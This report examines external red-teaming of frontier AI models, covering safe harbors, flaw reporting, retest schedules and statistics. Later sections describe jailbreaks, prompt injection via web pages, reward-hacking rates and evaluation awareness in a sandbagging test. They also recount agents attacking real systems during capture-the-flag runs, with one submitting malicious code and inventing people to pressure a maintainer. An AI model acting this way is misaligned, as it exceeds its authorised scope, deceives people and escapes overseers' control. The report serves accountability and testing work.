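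Testers can also have excellent access to the wrong version of a model. Until recently, according to Apollo, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. By then, a company may have been using earlier versions internally for months, and some recent incidents arose during internal use. Developers should therefore get little credit for announcing access until the testers report which versions they attacked, what they tried, and what they would have counted as a failure.

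### How developers deter uninvited researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) objects that developers' terms of service forbid much of the testing that outside researchers do through ordinary accounts. The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks, prompts or techniques that get a model past its safeguards. A developer could take legal action against researchers who broke the terms, or close their accounts, often without having to give a reason or hear an appeal. Losing an account is a serious penalty for researchers who need it for their other work.

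Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. Their coauthor Reid Southen, an artist, helped show that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Suspended researchers can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and opening a new account is difficult because Midjourney also blocks their credit cards and email addresses.

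The larger harm is that some research never gets done. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who choose milder attacks, avoid images, or share their most sensitive findings only with friends. Many work on Meta's Llama models because nobody can ban them from a model they run on their own computers, so they study the models that are easiest to test, not necessarily those that most people use.

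This evidence comes from informal conversations among the coauthors and their colleagues, and the coauthors withhold most details of the suspensions to protect people's identities. Outsiders therefore can't check how often suspensions happen or whether each one was unfair. The sample also leaves out people who were too worried to start testing, so it could understate the deterrent effect. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the 2024 workshop that real examples of deterred research would help the case for legal protection.

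Two US laws could also expose researchers to lawsuits. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorized access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. It isn't clear how either applies to tricking a model with words, but OpenAI has already accused *The New York Times* of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence for a copyright lawsuit.

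The Justice Department has a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who extracts customer records through a chatbot to prove a flaw is fairly clearly doing security research, but someone who shows that the same chatbot gives worse medical advice to women may not be.

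### Legal and technical safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbor, in which the developer would agree not to sue anyone who does good-faith research under its published rules, and would treat the work as authorized under both US laws. It would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If somebody else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith.

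The second is a technical safe harbor, which protects researchers' accounts, because a researcher with a legal promise but no account still can't test anything. Developers would make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers, and would restore their accounts after a mistaken ban. They would also agree not to use possible harm to the company's interests as a reason to limit research, which may be the proposal's most important commitment for accountability.

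A developer's automated systems can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal, because both type the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to handle this. The first is for universities or nonprofits to review researchers in advance and give them access through traceable keys. Meta has used the University of Michigan as such an intermediary for research on its social media data. This approach works at scale, but a developer could choose only friendly intermediaries. The second is for the developer to suspend accounts as usual but run a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent review. This requires less of the developer, but the researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting for a decision.

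Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) presented the idea to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They argued that Congress already encourages companies to protect security researchers but hasn't done the same for people who study AI safety.

### Reporting flaws

Researchers who have permission to look for flaws still need somewhere to report what they find. Carlini told the workshop that software security has rules about whom to tell and when, but that his own process for AI was to write a paper and post it online. If a flaw affects a model that hundreds of companies have built into their products, it isn't obvious who should be told first.

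*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes that researchers fill in a standard flaw report. Two of the paper's 34 authors, Longpre and Appel, summarize the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The flaw report would identify the system and time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy it violates, and include tags to help the developer set priorities. For bad outputs, it should also state how often they appear. "The model gave bomb instructions in 14 of 200 attempts with this prompt" is a finding a developer can check and later retest, while a screenshot of one bad answer might show a fluke.

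Developers would run flaw bounties that pay for safety problems as well as security ones. They would also replace the usual company email address with a reporting system that lets researchers stay anonymous and track the repair. Such a system helps hold developers to account because a researcher who emails a company and gets no reply has no shared record of when the company learned about the flaw.

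The third proposal is a disclosure coordination center, which would receive reports of flaws and pass them on to everyone affected. It is needed because flaws often transfer from one model to another. If a researcher tells only OpenAI about a jailbreak that also works on Claude and Gemini, Anthropic and Google may not learn of it until OpenAI has fixed its own model and the method is public. The center would know about dangerous flaws before most companies had fixed them, so it would need very good security.

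### What developers offer in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted parts of these proposals, mostly for researchers they select. Anthropic runs a public bug bounty for flaws in its infrastructure and code, but the May 2026 rules exclude jailbreaks and harmful output. The company promises not to sue researchers who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* contains a similar promise with the same condition, and explicitly excludes red-teaming of its models. Anthropic invites people in both documents to email it jailbreaks, but neither promise clearly covers the work of finding them.

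Anthropic has a separate program for jailbreaks. According to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants get free use of a copy of its latest model and filters. They can earn up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak (a method that works across a wide range of prompts) that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't reveal any jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The secrecy is understandable for biological weapons, but because the findings go only to the developer, the program can improve Anthropic's safeguards without holding it to account.

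In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty. It covers attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, for example through instructions hidden on a web page, but only if they work at least half the time. That threshold is high, since a criminal who tried an attack with a 10% success rate on 1,000 people would expect to succeed with 100 of them. Jailbreaks are out of scope here too, except in private campaigns. OpenAI has run one on biological risks that covers GPT-5.6, for which testers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its policy for assigning CVE numbers, which security teams use to track software flaws.

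OpenAI's legal promise may be broader than Anthropic's. Longpre and colleagues report that the company extended its safe harbor to research on model safety after reading an early draft of their proposal. A July 2024 version of its bug bounty rules confirms that OpenAI would protect "model issues research" that followed its policy. The 2026 announcement doesn't mention legal protection, so researchers should check the current rules before relying on the old ones.

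HackerOne (2026) published a standard AI safe harbor in January that any of its customers can adopt. Adopters promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to take legal action over it, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if others sue them. The promise applies only to systems the adopter owns or controls. A company that builds a product on another developer's model could therefore authorize tests of its own product, but not on that developer's behalf. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but doesn't name any AI developer that has adopted the safe harbor, and it doesn't mention account bans.

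### Could a safe harbor shelter misuse?

Longpre and colleagues argue that a criminal caught extracting weapon instructions could not gain protection just by claiming to do research, because protection would depend on conduct. To qualify, testers would have to obey the law, test only permitted systems, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They would also have to keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publishing them would be illegal. Someone who collected toxin recipes for six months and reported nothing would not qualify. HackerOne says its existing safe harbor for security research also excludes extortion.

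This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because a court can examine the conduct afterwards. It is less convincing for account suspensions, since a developer that leaves a suspicious account open may be giving a real attacker more time. The appeals process handles this better than advance exemptions do, because the developer can suspend the account at once, investigate, and restore it if the person turns out to be a researcher. With advance exemptions, the university or nonprofit that approved someone would be responsible for any misuse through its keys, which gives it a reason to check applicants carefully.

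A fixed disclosure period also works badly for some flaws. Ninety days may be enough to repair one company's filter, but a jailbreak that works on every major model could still be dangerous after that. For such flaws, the researcher and the developer should agree on a longer delay, and someone other than the developer should be able to end it. Otherwise, a company could keep an embarrassing finding secret indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

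Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that the company should not have sole discretion to decide whether research was in good faith. Anthropic still reserves that discretion. A researcher with an unflattering result has the most reason to worry about that clause. Under HackerOne's rules for security research, both sides are instead supposed to refer to common best practices when they disagree. That standard is vague, but it gives a researcher some basis for disputing the company's judgment.

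No company can promise testers immunity from criminal law. In some places, deliberately getting an image generator to produce illegal material is a crime even if the tester is trying to show that the safeguards don't work. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, create safe harbors for such tests. Until governments do, careful researchers will probably leave testing for some of the worst failures to people with government authorization.

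## Deciding when and how often to test

Even a tester with excellent access examines only one version of a system, usually for a few days or weeks. The developer may change the system soon afterwards, and attackers keep inventing new methods either way. A testing program therefore needs a schedule, and its reports should state how long readers can rely on each result.

### Why results go stale

The most obvious reason to test again is a new version of the model. On August 6, 2026, four weeks after releasing its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI put new versions of two of them, Sol and Luna, into ChatGPT, while its coding product Codex kept using the July versions. Anyone who reads that "GPT-5.6 Sol" resisted an attack needs to know which version the tester attacked.

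OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which documents the August release, also shows how much safety scores can change between updates. One test simulates long, difficult conversations about self-harm and measures the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policy. GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous everyday model in ChatGPT, scored 85% after an update in May and 97% after another in June. Sol, one of the models that replaced it in August, scored 90%. OpenAI builds the test from hard cases, so these scores don't show how often the models break the policy in ordinary use. But anyone still relying on the June result in August would have overestimated how well Sol did on this test.

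Developers can also change what surrounds a model, such as by loosening a filter, giving the model a web browser, or altering how several copies of it work together. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes substitute a compressed or weaker model when their servers are overloaded, without telling anyone. Some evaluators have had a model change mid-test, which made their earlier results useless.

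A test result can become outdated even if the developer changes nothing. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a safeguard that held in January could have failed in March.

Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments in January 2026 and found "one-off snapshots with unknown shelf-life". Developers often updated their systems without letting outsiders reassess the risks, or gave outsiders access only after the changes were live. This is an informed judgment rather than a count, based partly on the reviewers' own experience. OpenAI's account of its hired assessors fits this finding, since it focuses on tests of early versions before a launch.

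### Matching the schedule to the rate of change

Brundage and colleagues propose testing each part of a developer's work about as often as it changes. A company's governance, safety culture and incident response change slowly, so testers would review them in depth once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would each trigger a review. A model's behavior and settings can change any day, so automated checks would monitor them continuously and raise an alert when the system departs from the version testers examined. Speed of change is only a starting point, because a rare change that could cause a catastrophe deserves more attention than a frequent harmless one.

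A red team's yearly review might include a simulated attack to see whether the developer's staff notice and respond. At each release, the team would return for one to four weeks. The continuous check could be a script that sends the same few hundred attacks every night and counts how many succeed. Such a script costs little and quickly detects changes, but its results seldom show the cause, and it doesn't create new attacks. New attack techniques should therefore trigger a test too, even if researchers first demonstrated them on a competitor's model.

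Developers already do some of this themselves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before release, and planned to continue while the model was in use. When it built GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked, a practice engineers call regression testing.

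Regression tests show whether a repair lasted. But a developer can train its model against the known attacks, so passing the tests gradually becomes weaker evidence that the model would resist unfamiliar ones. External testers should therefore keep some attacks private, at least until they have used them on the next version.

Outsiders also need a way to know when a model has changed. Brundage and colleagues mention stampr-AI, an early project that checks whether the "fingerprint" of a model behind a public interface has changed. Testers can use this to decide when to look again, but not to judge whether the change was dangerous.

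### Results that expire

A test report can make its own limits explicit. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If one of them changes materially, the conclusion is downgraded automatically until someone has reviewed it. A simpler option is a fixed end date. The two work well together, as in this made-up finding:

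> In tests that ended on March 6, 11 of 400 attempts got past the biological safeguards of version 3.2 in the chat app, with filter 7 on and web browsing off. This result expires on September 6, or earlier if there is a material change to the model, the filter or the tools.

The end date on a test result accounts for new attacks, which can undermine the result even while every listed condition still holds. It also works without the developer's cooperation. The clause that ends the result's validity when a listed condition changes depends on somebody reporting the change, so the contract should require the developer to tell testers about updates in advance.

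Other industries have similar rules. Companies certified for information security must maintain their controls and correct weaknesses as conditions change. An aviation organization must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. AI developers change their products far more often, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should require a new assessment. Financial auditors have rough numerical thresholds for what counts as material.

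Deciding whether an update calls for new tests is hard because the same update can be material for one finding and immaterial for another. OpenAI's August update is an example. OpenAI found that Sol's decline on the self-harm test was statistically significant, but it saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users. It gave the new versions the same risk ratings for biology and cybersecurity, and the same safeguards, as the July versions. A tester who had measured self-harm responses in June would have had good reason to repeat the work, while one who had measured help with cyberattacks on the July version would have had less reason.

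One way to define a material change is to list kinds of change, such as new weights, a new tool or a looser filter. A list is easy to apply, but it will include some trivial updates and miss a small edit that has large effects. Another way is to measure behavior, for example by requiring a new test whenever the success rate of a fixed set of attacks doubles. This detects changes of any origin, but only if they affect the attacks in the set. A contract could use both definitions and require a retest if either is met. Each new version should always be compared with the last one outsiders tested. Otherwise, a developer could make ten small changes in a row, each below the threshold, without ever triggering a retest.

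### What it costs to test every update

Suppose a developer updates its model every six weeks, and outsiders test one version every 26 weeks, just before its release. Users spend six weeks on the tested version and the other 20 weeks, or 77% of the time, on four later versions that no outsider has tested.

The table compares this schedule with three others, using invented prices. A full test takes four weeks and costs $200,000, while a short test takes one week and costs $40,000. We assume the developer finishes each version early enough that pre-release testing doesn't delay the release.

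| Schedule over 26 weeks | Weeks users spend without outside results | Weeks of testing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full test, before release | 20 | 4 | $200,000 |
| Full test of all five versions, before release | 0 | 20 | $1 million |
| Full test of all five versions, starting on release day | 18 | 20 | $1 million |
| One full test and four short ones, before release | 0 | 8 | $360,000 |

The timing of tests can matter as much as their frequency. Starting each test on release day costs five times as much as the original schedule and gains only two weeks, because the results arrive four weeks after release and the developer replaces the version two weeks later.

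The last schedule achieves the most for the effort it takes. In a short test, the red team reruns its earlier attacks and tries new ones on whatever the developer changed. The zero in the table makes this schedule look slightly better than it is, because four of the five versions get only a week of testing, and a change to one part of a system can open a weakness in another. The testers could choose at random which version gets the full test and tell the developer late, so that the developer can't prepare one version specially.

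A frontier developer can easily afford a million dollars every six months, but skilled testers are harder to find, and full tests of every version would occupy a team for 20 of 26 weeks on a single model. Testing also delays releases, and few companies would willingly hold each version for four weeks of a six-week cycle. The developer should release urgent fixes at once, such as a fix for a flaw that criminals are already exploiting, and have outsiders test them in the following days.

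### Repeated testing by the US and UK governments

In the best-documented continuing program, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), work with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies described the program in September 2025.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, over about a year, the company went from consulting the two institutes to giving them access at various stages of development. The institutes attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks, before and after release. They could use models with every level of protection, from none to full. Anthropic also gave them design details, a record of known weaknesses and the scores its filters assigned to each attempt. In the busiest periods, the teams were in contact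 every day.

Anthropic gives five examples of what the testers found but no total. Most disguised harmful requests so that the filters missed them. The company patched some of these weaknesses and improved its detection of others. One universal jailbreak exposed a problem with the overall design, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. The testers also built a system that improved attacks automatically, and Anthropic was still using its results to strengthen the filters when it published the post.

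AISI started attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. OpenAI turned off account bans for the testers and built special configurations to follow up on their findings.

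This work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of its filters. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and developing them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

CAISI examined a different risk, the security of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. In July 2025 it found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers and found a way to exploit them only after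 further analysis, so a team with four days might have reported them as harmless.

Nearly all these details come from the companies. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that it had in-depth access and calls the collaboration successful, but gives no figures. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, refers readers to the companies' posts. So the public doesn't know how many problems were still unfixed when the posts appeared. The institutes knew more than most red teams, because they could attack the repaired versions and see whether the fixes worked.

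That last step has not always gone smoothly. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, it took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. OpenAI may well have fixed the weakness, but outsiders had no confirmation of this when the model was released. AISI later found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, according to the software vendor Penligent.

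A series of tests can show how much harder safeguards have become to break, whereas a single report that testers broke them again would make it look as if nothing had improved. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but finding one for biological misuse took an expert 40 times as long in one leading system as in another released six months earlier. AISI notes that the effort required is rising only for certain models and kinds of request.

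The program has since grown. In May 2026, AISI announced an agreement with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing, and by July AISI was also red-teaming the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents.

### Public testing without permission

Outsiders can test a released model repeatedly without any agreement, provided the developer doesn't close their accounts. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks for comparing models' safety. It developed 12 of them with the chipmaker Nvidia (Gray Swan, 2026). Gray Swan draws on attacks from its public contests, which have a community of over 23,000 red-teamers. The company pays for the public tests itself, controls what it publishes and lets others reuse the results.

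One benchmark measures reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to score well on a task without doing it properly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, across 25 scenarios, to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Another benchmark hides malicious instructions in material the model has to read. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

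TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* explains that Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. If an agent had 100 such chances a day and cheated as often as in the test, a rate of 0.8% would mean almost one dishonest act a day, and 4.1% would mean about four.

These rates depend heavily on the test. Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That was the best score on CheatBench, but Opus ranked behind several OpenAI models on Gray Swan's test. Readers who want to know whether a model has improved should therefore compare results from the same test over time, using dated records of the models and methods. For example,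 the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's press release is 0.7%, slightly below the lowest rate in the press reports, but the release covers a partly different group of models.

Gray Swan has the usual contractor's conflict of interest, since it also sells private evaluations to developers, but it publishes a policy on such conflicts. Nvidia's involvement doesn't seem to have led to lenient treatment, since one of its models did worst on the benchmark that tests resistance to hidden instructions. However, that benchmark was not one of the 12 the companies developed together.

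Unlike the government institutes, Gray Swan can't use the tracker to test unreleased safeguards or switch off one layer of protection at a time. It tests models only after the public has started using them, but no developer can postpone a test or veto the result. In its first week, the tracker offered only a starting point for comparison. It will become much more useful for accountability if Gray Swan reruns the tests after updates, including those that developers don't announce.

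### Why a bank's schedule is too slow

The European Union already requires repeated adversarial testing in finance. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, major financial firms must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. The testers study the criminals and hostile states most likely to attack a firm, then imitate their methods against systems in live use. Supervisors can ask a firm to test more often or less often. The Act also requires simpler tests of important systems at least once a year.

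Testing a bank every three years is defensible because attacking live payment systems is expensive and can disrupt them, and banks tend to replace their core systems slowly. But an AI model updated every six weeks would go through 26 versions in that time. On that schedule, a developer tested in December 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's most capable model, would not have needed another test until December 2026. By then, OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 in a single year.

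Regulators could still borrow parts of the rule for AI, especially testing live systems and letting a supervisor demand earlier tests. They would need to require the full test for each major new model and shorter tests after material changes. A year would be a reasonable maximum gap between tests, since Brundage and colleagues recommend reviewing even the slowest-changing parts of a developer's work that often.

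## Running the tests and interpreting the results

Once a program has testers, access and a schedule, the testers have to decide exactly what they are checking and what would count as failure. Two guides from 2026 explain how to do this. OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* in May, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies representing nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July. The network's guide covers tests graded by software and expressly leaves out red-teaming, but much of its advice on planning and record-keeping suits red teams too.

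OpenAI has an obvious stake in how outsiders test its models, but most of its advice would make the tests more rigorous and its models look more dangerous. The exception is its warning that testers with too large a budget could overstate a risk. That may be true, but the testers should set the budget.

### From a claim to a finding

A test starts with a claim specific enough for a red team to try to prove it false, such as "A skilled attacker with a week and $5,000 cannot get our chat app to write working ransomware." This claim specifies the attacker, the product, the resources and the harm, whereas "Our chat app is secure" is too vague to test.

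OpenAI distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how it compares with other models. Each kind of claim calls for a different harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and chances to retry. To find out what a model can do, testers should use the strongest harness a capable user would have. To test safeguards, they should build the strongest attack that the attacker in question could mount. To compare models, they should give all of them the same harness or the same fixed set of harnesses. A standard comparison doesn't show that a model "cannot" carry out a cyberattack, because the model might succeed with a stronger harness.

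Next, the testers write down what counts as a failure, including whether to count cases where the app produces ransomware that needs two hours of repair before it runs. A team that decides after seeing the code can be strict or lenient depending on whom it wants to please. The International Network therefore recommends preregistration, in which testers document and approve their experiments, and even draft the report, before they receive the model. If an AI model grades the answers, people should check its grades on a representative sample.

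The testers also have to decide how to count repeated tries. If one try in ten succeeds for every harmful request, the success rate per try is 10%, but an attacker who tries each request ten times will get an answer to most of them. Both measures are correct, so a team that hasn't chosen one in advance can report whichever it prefers.

Red teams should hold back some requests for the final measurement. The International Network calls refining a method on the same items that produce the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for refinement and the rest for the final result. A red team could develop a jailbreak on 80 harmful requests and then measure it on 20 it has never tried. Otherwise, the team might report a jailbreak as universal when it works only on the 80 requests used to develop it.

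Before testing, the team records the exact model version, the company serving it, the settings, the safeguards in force, the tools and the version of the team's test code, because small differences in setup can change the result. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in long simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model kept the relevant details. Testers with a simpler harness would have underestimated the model.

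The budget matters just as much. When AISI let models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million in a simulated network, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI concludes that such a score describes performance at that budget and is only a lower bound on what the model can do. It also suggests reporting the expected cost per success. If an attack works once in 100 tries and each try costs $2, a success costs about $200, which most criminals can afford.

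A team should also set its stopping rule in advance, so that it can't stop testing as soon as the results look good. AISI has released a tool that keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough.

The team starts with a small trial to catch broken tasks, then reads transcripts as well as counting scores, because scores alone can mislead. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, the model's apparent successes implied that it could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours when human reviewers threw out the successes it had achieved by exploiting loopholes. A model can also look weaker than it is if a missing file makes a task impossible or if the model refuses a task it could have done.

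A second team should then try to reproduce any serious finding from the written record alone, on the same version of the model. It needs several attempts, because a model's answers vary even at settings meant to remove randomness. If it can't reproduce the finding, it should first check whether the developer has changed a filter in the meantime. Contracts should therefore require developers to keep the tested version available for some months. Testers should tell the developer about a dangerous flaw without waiting for the second team's results.

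### What zero successes prove

Suppose a red team makes 3,000 attempts to get past a safeguard and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n unsuccessful attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. For 3,000 attempts, the bound is 0.1%. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

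An attacker who keeps trying can succeed even if each try has only a 0.1% chance of working. With 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The table gives the same calculation for other test sizes.

| Attempts, none successful | Upper bound on the success rate | Attacker's chance at that rate, with 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost 100% |
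| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |

The last column shows the worst case consistent with the test results, and the true rate may be far lower. But to show with a clean test that an attacker with 1,000 tries has less than a 5% chance of success, a developer needs about 58,000 attempts. Few human red teams could make that many, so a claim this strong usually requires automated attacks.

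If one of the 3,000 attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate rises only from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The practical difference is much larger, because the developer now knows that an attack works and the attacker who found it can use it again.

### Why skilled attackers break the formula

The formula requires independent attempts, but a red team's attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the 3,000 attempts consist of 30 ideas, each reworded 100 times. If all the rewordings of an idea work or fail together, the team has made only 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound is about 10%, a hundred times higher than for 3,000 independent attempts.

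Skilled attackers also learn from each refusal and adjust their next attempt, whereas the formula uses the same chance of success, p, for every attempt. After AISI's red team found its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, it used OpenAI's Codex to build a harness that reapplied the method to each new request. The chance of success was presumably low before the discovery and very high afterward, so no single value of p describes both.

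Account bans help the developer by limiting how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who is banned after 20 attempts has only a 2% chance of succeeding at least once, though opening more accounts raises that chance.

For skilled attackers, the hours of expert work needed to find a successful attack are often a better measure than the share of attempts that succeed, because that share depends on how many failed attempts the experts happen to make along the way. AISI compared two systems' biological safeguards and eventually broke both, but the result is still easy to interpret because one took an expert 40 times as long to break as the other.

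Hours are also an imperfect measure, because skilled attackers get more productive as they work. If four experts spend 200 hours without a success, the formula implies that a break takes at least 67 hours on average, but only if the last hour was no more productive than the first. It is safer to report the 200 hours, who the experts were and what they knew about the system. Reports should also include the cost of computing, since automated attacks can replace much of the experts' time.

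### When the failure rate changes

A rising failure rate may mean that the safeguards have become weaker or that the testers have become better. For example, if a red team gets past a filter in 2% of attempts in spring and 6% in autumn, it can check which explanation is right by running both sets of attacks against both the spring and autumn versions of the filter.

| | Spring version | Autumn version |
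|---|---|---|
| Spring attacks | 2% | 0.5% |
| Autumn attacks | 12% | 6% |

The autumn version is harder to break with either set of attacks. The second row is the better evidence of this, since the developer had never seen the autumn attacks. The overall success rate rose because the team's attacks had improved more than the developer's defenses.

METR took similar care when it expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software. It announced the change and re-evaluated models under the new setup, so that readers wouldn't mistake a change in the measurements for a change in the models. A red team can do this only if it can still use the old version of the model.

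### Models that recognize a test

Some models can tell that they are being tested, which makes good behavior harder to interpret. Apollo Research examined whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform after learning that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly, so its behavior gave little sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples, and none of the comparison samples, its reasoning traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment.

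The high scores show that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag in this test, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do when it saw no sign of a test. Even if its traces had mentioned no suspicion of being tested, it might still have recognized the test. The International Network warns that a model may do so without writing it down, and that measuring this unspoken awareness is an unsolved research problem.

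The same doubt applies less to red-teaming a safeguard that is a separate filter, since a filter that blocks certain words will block them whether or not it is being tested. It applies much more to tests of how an agent behaves on its own. In summer 2026, testers discovered that models can also mistake a real situation for a test, when models attacked real systems while describing them as part of an exercise.

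### AISI's run of July 2026

The incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a secret, the "flag". As is usual in capability tests, the models ran without their cyber safeguards.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models between July 25 and 28. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations outside the exercise. Seventeen of these actions involved Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5, and the other two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

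No model broke out of its test environment. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks this mistake encouraged the agents to break the rules but doesn't fully explain why they did, because agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

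The other weakness was that nobody was monitoring the exercise itself. Some of the behavior started three days before AISI's general security system detected unusual traffic on July 28. Staff then stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

The runs were also not independent of each other. One agent publicly posted messages and account details for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's model had left behind. Ten runs in 122 therefore can't be read as a reliable 8% rate of misbehavior. A single agent took most of the 19 actions.

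Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some critics thought the agents obviously should not have had open internet access. They had a point, because OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped from one of its tests and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

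### Irregular's test environment

Irregular is a security company that builds and runs simulated cyberattacks for developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Its environment had internet access, although it was not supposed to and the models' instructions described it as offline.

In one exercise, Irregular gave its fictional target a name that matched a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's staff normally check for such overlaps but missed this one because the site was little known. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a few, models from different companies attacked the real site on separate occasions.

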